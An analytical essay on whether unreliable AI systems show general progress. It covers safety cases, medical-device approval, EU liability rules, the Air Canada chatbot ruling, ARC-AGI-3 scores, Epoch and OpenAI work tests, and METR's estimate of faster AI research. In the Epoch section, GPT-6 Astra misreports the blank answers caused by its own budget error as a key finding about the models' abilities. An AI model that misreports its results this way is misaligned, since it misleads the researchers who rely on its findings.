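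But a safety case is reliable only if the people who write it are honest about the risks. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, largely because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of service. A company that has already announced the launch date of its AI agent would be similarly tempted to assume the agent is safe. An independent reviewer with the power to delay the launch would help more than a longer safety case.

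### Diagnosis with and without a doctor

American rules treat medical software that advises a doctor differently from software that makes decisions on its own. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that reads a patient's record and recommends a drug can fall outside medical-device regulation if the doctor can independently review the test results and guidelines behind the recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the program.

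IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018 after a trial that enrolled 900 patients in ordinary clinics. The trial's designers had decided in advance that the system must detect significantly more than 85 per cent of cases and clear significantly more than 82.5 per cent of patients without the condition. It achieved 87.2 and 90.7 per cent respectively.

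These figures are far below the three to five nines the Princeton researchers suggest for high-stakes autonomous work. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the condition, the system would miss about 13 of them and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist. This error rate can still be acceptable because the specialist corrects the false alarms, patients who test negative return for another test in a year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise not be examined at all. A system that decided alone whether to operate on a patient would need to be much more accurate.

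The 2016 law's exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that only advised a doctor about retinal photographs would also need to satisfy the FDA. The comparison therefore involves more than autonomy, but it does show that a regulator can set a meaningful numerical standard once the task, the patients and the next step in their care are known.

### Liability after a failure

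Liability law applies after something has gone wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

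Proving a defect in an AI system can be difficult, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product breaches relevant mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once Article 15 applies, a provider that fails to meet it could therefore also be more likely to lose a claim for damages.

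It is less clear whether one harmful mistake by a system that is right 99.99 per cent of the time counts as a defect, because people may not be entitled to expect perfection. But a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice suggests that the failure rate could matter. The court held that if pacemakers of one model had an abnormally high risk of failing, each of them could count as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty.

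The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, unless people use the property or data only for work. It also excludes purely financial losses. A company whose coding agent deleted its business database would have to rely on its contract or other law, as would a customer who bought an expensive ticket on a chatbot's advice.

The Air Canada customer, Jake Moffatt, won his case on other grounds. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The correct policy was on another page of the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which page to trust.

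The airline was ordered to pay Moffatt only about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. But the decision still gives companies a reason to keep records of their testing, because the tribunal asked what care the airline had taken, not how often the chatbot was wrong. A chatbot with a 99.9 per cent success rate could still have misled Moffatt, but its owner would have had a better defence.

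### Rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, their developers must evaluate the models, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 does not set requirements for accuracy and robustness like those in Article 15.

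Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which focuses on severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The code lists unreliable performance as one tendency that might contribute to a risk, but sets no acceptable rate for it. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's commitment on who manages systemic risk inside a company. The commitment requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and to provide enough staff, money and computing power. The report compares these measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, whose management methods the code has adopted without their failure rates.

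The difference makes sense because a model that gives usable help with a weapon in one attempt out of 100 could be extremely dangerous, since the user can keep trying. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to dismiss a dangerous ability because it is unreliable. The relevant measure for such risks is pass@k, success on at least one of k attempts, whereas a customer who depends on an agent cares about pass^k, success on every attempt. A model could therefore satisfy the rules on severe risk and still get one refund in ten wrong.

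### Whether fixed thresholds suit open-ended systems

Many developers sell assistants that people use for almost anything, and the success rate of such a product depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an assistant is right 99.9 per cent of the time on emails and 90 per cent of the time on contracts. If 1 per cent of requests concern contracts and the rest concern emails, its success rate is 99.8 per cent. If half concern contracts, the rate is about 95 per cent. A legal minimum of 99 per cent would allow the same assistant in the first case and forbid it in the second.

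Tamponi and colleagues propose setting requirements in layers, with general standards for shared principles and standards for each domain that identify its particular risks and suitable tests. Regulators could then demand more of an AI assistant when it writes contracts than when it writes emails. A shared collection of methods, which providers could add to, would keep the tests from going out of date.

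*Governance-as-Code* (2026) offers a way to turn "appropriate" into a number for generative AI. The provider has to meet

*τ* = max(*f*, *b* − *δ*)

where *b* is the robustness level it claims in its technical documentation, *δ* is the largest drop it declares tolerable and *f* is a minimum for the domain. If the provider claims 95 per cent and tolerates a drop of three points, it has to reach 92 per cent. With a minimum of 90 per cent, a provider that claimed only 91 would have to reach 90 and not 88.

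The formula makes the choices visible, but it depends heavily on *f*. Without a minimum, a provider could lower its own target by claiming less. The paper suggests taking *f* from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard, but the robustness standard doesn't exist yet, and a general benchmark may be a poor guide to a particular company's customers.

The Act partly avoids the problem by regulating uses. If a company adapts a general assistant to select job applicants, it takes on the provider's duties for the new system. Under the Omnibus, the original developer must tell the company about the assistant's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The objection is therefore convincing against a single threshold for everything an assistant might do, but much weaker against a threshold for a declared use, like the one in the IDx-DR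 trial.

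## Whether unreliable systems can still show general progress

An unreliable system can still be evidence of general progress, because some successes are hard to explain without general ability, no matter how often the system fails at other tasks. In 2026 AI models proved famous conjectures and worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, but failed at ordinary office work. Supporters of the three views weigh these results differently, and a rule from probability theory helps to judge which weights are reasonable.

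### How much a success counts

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result | general) / P(result | narrow)

Here, a "general" system can handle most kinds of intellectual work, including unfamiliar ones. A "narrow" system's abilities don't extend far beyond the tasks its developers prepared it for. Real systems fall between the two, but using two clear-cut hypotheses makes the arithmetic easier.

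A robust narrow product is weak evidence of generality, since a company can build a dependable invoice processor without anything close to general intelligence. Dependable success on unfamiliar kinds of tasks is much stronger evidence, because a narrow system would rarely achieve it.

| Result | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the system is general |
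|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes invoices dependably | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Can't process invoices dependably | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Handles unfamiliar tasks dependably | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| Can't handle unfamiliar tasks dependably | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 10% |

With these numbers, a hard task is informative mainly when the system succeeds, and an easy task mainly when it fails. This explains much of the dispute. Cotra counts hard tasks that a model has solved at least once, while Marcus collects easy questions that models got wrong, so each uses the kind of result that is most informative for their side.

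A system that handled unfamiliar tasks but couldn't process invoices would have a combined likelihood ratio of 12 × 0.25, or 3, which would raise the chance that it is general from 20 to 43 per cent. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two results are independent given whether the system is general, but results often aren't. Ten wrong refunds with a single cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and so are ten theorems that a model proved by the same trick.

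### Which failures count against generality

Readiness for unsupervised use and generality are separate hypotheses, and the same failure can be much stronger evidence against one than the other. Suppose an agent gets two refunds in 100 wrong. A system with a true success rate of 99.9 per cent would do that badly in only about one test in 200, so an airline that needs 99.9 per cent has good reason to reject the agent. But a competent clerk might also get two wrong, so the errors are almost worthless as evidence against generality.

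One way to judge a failure is to ask whether a capable person in the same position would have failed too. People make slips, and they can't follow a policy that nobody showed them. A failure is stronger evidence against general progress if the system had everything it needed and still ignored an obvious sign that something was wrong, or if it kept making the same mistake in slightly different forms. KataGo's repeated losses to variations on one ring of stones are a good example, though they are evidence only about Go.

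### Proofs of open conjectures

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, which a computer can check, so people can trust the result without relying on the models' general accuracy. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released the month before, reported a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

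A proof of an open conjecture is strong evidence that a model does more than repeat solutions from its training data, because there was no solution to repeat. It is weaker evidence that the model is general, since a system that was very good only at mathematics might have found the same proof. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes separate capability scores for different subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a record score of 170 for GPT-6 Astra in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. GPT-6 Astra was close to the lead in software engineering too, so its ability was far from limited to mathematics.

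An AI system's failed attempts at a proof are very weak evidence against its generality, because human mathematicians also produce plenty of them. Errors matter more in products, which usually have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to filter them out.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two test setups

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of a benchmark Chollet devised, tests unfamiliar tasks more directly. It gives a system small turn-based games without explaining the rules or goal, and scores it partly on how many moves it needs. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post on the next model releases, reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

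By September the results looked very different. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports scores under two setups that differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
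| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had complained in the summer, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the standard setup, that discarding the model's reasoning and cutting off its older moves made it hard for the model to learn during a game. It said its own products do neither. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using one setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

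A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play worse, so the lower score isn't much evidence against generality. But deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and the scores under the standard setup were erratic as well as lower. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed, and it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. In the adapted setup it never scored below 96.7 per cent. A company that built a product on this model could lose a third of the model's performance by choosing poor memory settings.

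The number of moves may be better evidence than the score. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even in games the systems solved. Instead, in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, which blind search would not achieve.

A high score is still possible without a general model, which lowers the likelihood ratio. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the benchmark's competition with 72.56 per cent, using an entry that runs offline. The conditions differ, so this score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 per cent, but it suggests that engineers can get quite far by preparing a system for this kind of game. ARC Prize doesn't treat even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed-ended and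 behave the same way every time.

### Epoch's work tasks

Epoch AI also tests models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. People grade the output by the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and a model has to meet every item to pass. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. They warn that 65 per cent doesn't mean the models are 65 per cent of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier items.

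*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tied on Epoch's general capability index. A buyer who compared them by the index alone would have missed most of that difference.

No model met Epoch's standard on any task, but that result overstates how poorly the models did. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing the tasks that models pass leaves only tasks that they fail. Two Claude models also matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, so a model can miss Epoch's standard and still be good enough for some employers.

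One of the October failures illustrates the difference between the two kinds of error. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. A careful researcher could easily make that mistake. GPT-6 Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most researchers would have asked why so many results were blank, so the second error is much stronger evidence that the model lacked something general, perhaps the habit of doubting its own work.

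The models were also weak at picking up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart in a different style. This is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 results, in which a comparable model learned new rules faster than people. Feedback may explain the difference. A game responds to every move, so a player with a wrong theory soon finds out, but a model working from example charts gets no sign that its own chart is bad.

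### OpenAI's research tasks

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed real requests from its own researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users.

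Those rates are low for a company whose GPT-6 Astra can finish some of METR's week-long tasks. Whether a program can check the work doesn't by itself explain the spread, since engineers can test inference code too. Such code also has to run fast and work with a lot of other software, which may be where the agents fail.

Earlier figures depended more on human help. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If bad work is more likely than good work to have an uncertain outcome, leaving those tasks out overstates the success rate.

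The agents' odds of success nearly tripled in the seven months from March to October, from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept growing at that pace, the agents would reach a 90 per cent success rate in early 2028 and 99 per cent in mid-2029. Two data points can't support a forecast, and impossible requests might put 99 per cent out of reach, but the calculation shows how agents that succeed about half the time can be improving rapidly and still be years away from a dependable product.

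### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues included research tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

According to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design might clear the bar without being useful, for example if it had no serious flaw but nobody would bother to run it. In that case, the models' judgement has improved in a year even though they have not yet produced anything METR wants.

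The philosophy result is better evidence against generality because METR compared the models with people. Designing a useful test is difficult for people too, so if METR's staff also rejected most designs from outside researchers, a rejected AI design would be little evidence against generality. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish, which would also make it hard to refute any of the three views.

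### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's other November result, by contrast, was an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). On the main published measure, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

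Outsiders can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public models alone tell a less clear story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could read their scores as a single jump with an otherwise unchanged pace, and thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

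Faster research isn't in itself evidence of generality, since a narrow tool that only wrote code could also speed it up. The size of the effect matters more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods as well as more computing power. If AI improves only the methods, they have to advance more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 allowing for uncertainty.
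2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close. But small changes in the calculation's inputs produce large changes in its result. If better methods had previously supplied half of all progress, and AI caused the whole acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall pace would imply a labour speed-up of 2.6 to 25 times after the first two steps.

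How much generality the result implies depends heavily on where the speed-up falls in that range. If a tool makes some parts of a researcher's job instantaneous and doesn't affect the rest, it has to do 90 per cent of the job to make the researcher 10 times as fast, which would be difficult for a tool that could only write code. A speed-up of 2.6 times requires only about 60 per cent. Cotra's central figure would therefore be quite strong evidence of broad ability, while the low end is compatible with a very good coding assistant. OpenAI's September report supports some caution, because high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

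A small experiment gives a cleaner but narrower comparison. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Success was easy to measure by the script's running time, and a person was in charge throughout, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do alone on a vaguer problem.

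### How the three views did

On the Princeton researchers' view, impressive capability and poor readiness will continue side by side, and the results from Epoch and OpenAI fit this well. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. ARC-AGI-3 also supports the case for engineering, since changing GPT-6 Astra's memory setup raised its score by 37 points without changing the model. The chart-making task is weak evidence against the view, because Epoch's staff began to automate it once a new general model was good enough, apparently without a separate reliability programme for charts. Still, "acceptable most of the time" is far below 99.9 per cent. The Princeton view also doesn't cover mathematical conjectures.

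Marcus (2026) made the most specific forecast that evidence has since tested. On the day ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores, his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* called the robustness of the model's abilities "THE key question". He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real tasks and to perform best where a program can verify the answer. The November results from Epoch and METR broadly support this forecast.

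Marcus was less convincing about the cause. GPT-6 Astra kept track of the games in a compact symbolic notation, which he called "extraordinarily" vindicating. But according to ARC Prize, the model developed the notation itself while playing. That supports his claim that symbolic models of the world are useful, but counts against his older claim that ordinary training wouldn't produce them.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's model "almost" AGI, meaning AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still found areas where it fell well behind people, but simple errors and made-up facts were no longer the cause. If he is right, the failures on easy tasks that would count most against generality are disappearing, and the dispute is moving to harder work, where failure is weaker evidence against generality.

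Forecasters who look first at capability correctly predicted progress but underestimated its speed. In January, Cotra expected the longest 50 per cent time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours near the top of her range. In METR's November results, it was roughly a working week. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. These forecasters also expect occasional successes to become regular ones, which is consistent with OpenAI's rise from 23 to 46 per cent. Their view is weakest on the judgement tasks, because success on them is hard to recognise and reward.

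The three camps agree on most of these facts but disagree about what to compare them with. Cotra compares the 46 per cent success rate with the March figure, which was half as high. A company deciding whether to let an agent work alone would focus on the 54 per cent failure rate. Marcus asks whether the successes are mostly in checkable work and the failures mostly in uncheckable work. Further testing could answer his question. If models' scores on judgement tasks rise a year or two after their scores on checkable tasks, the lag was probably a matter of training. If checkable scores keep rising and judgement stays at "borderline", Marcus will have a much better case that something general is missing.
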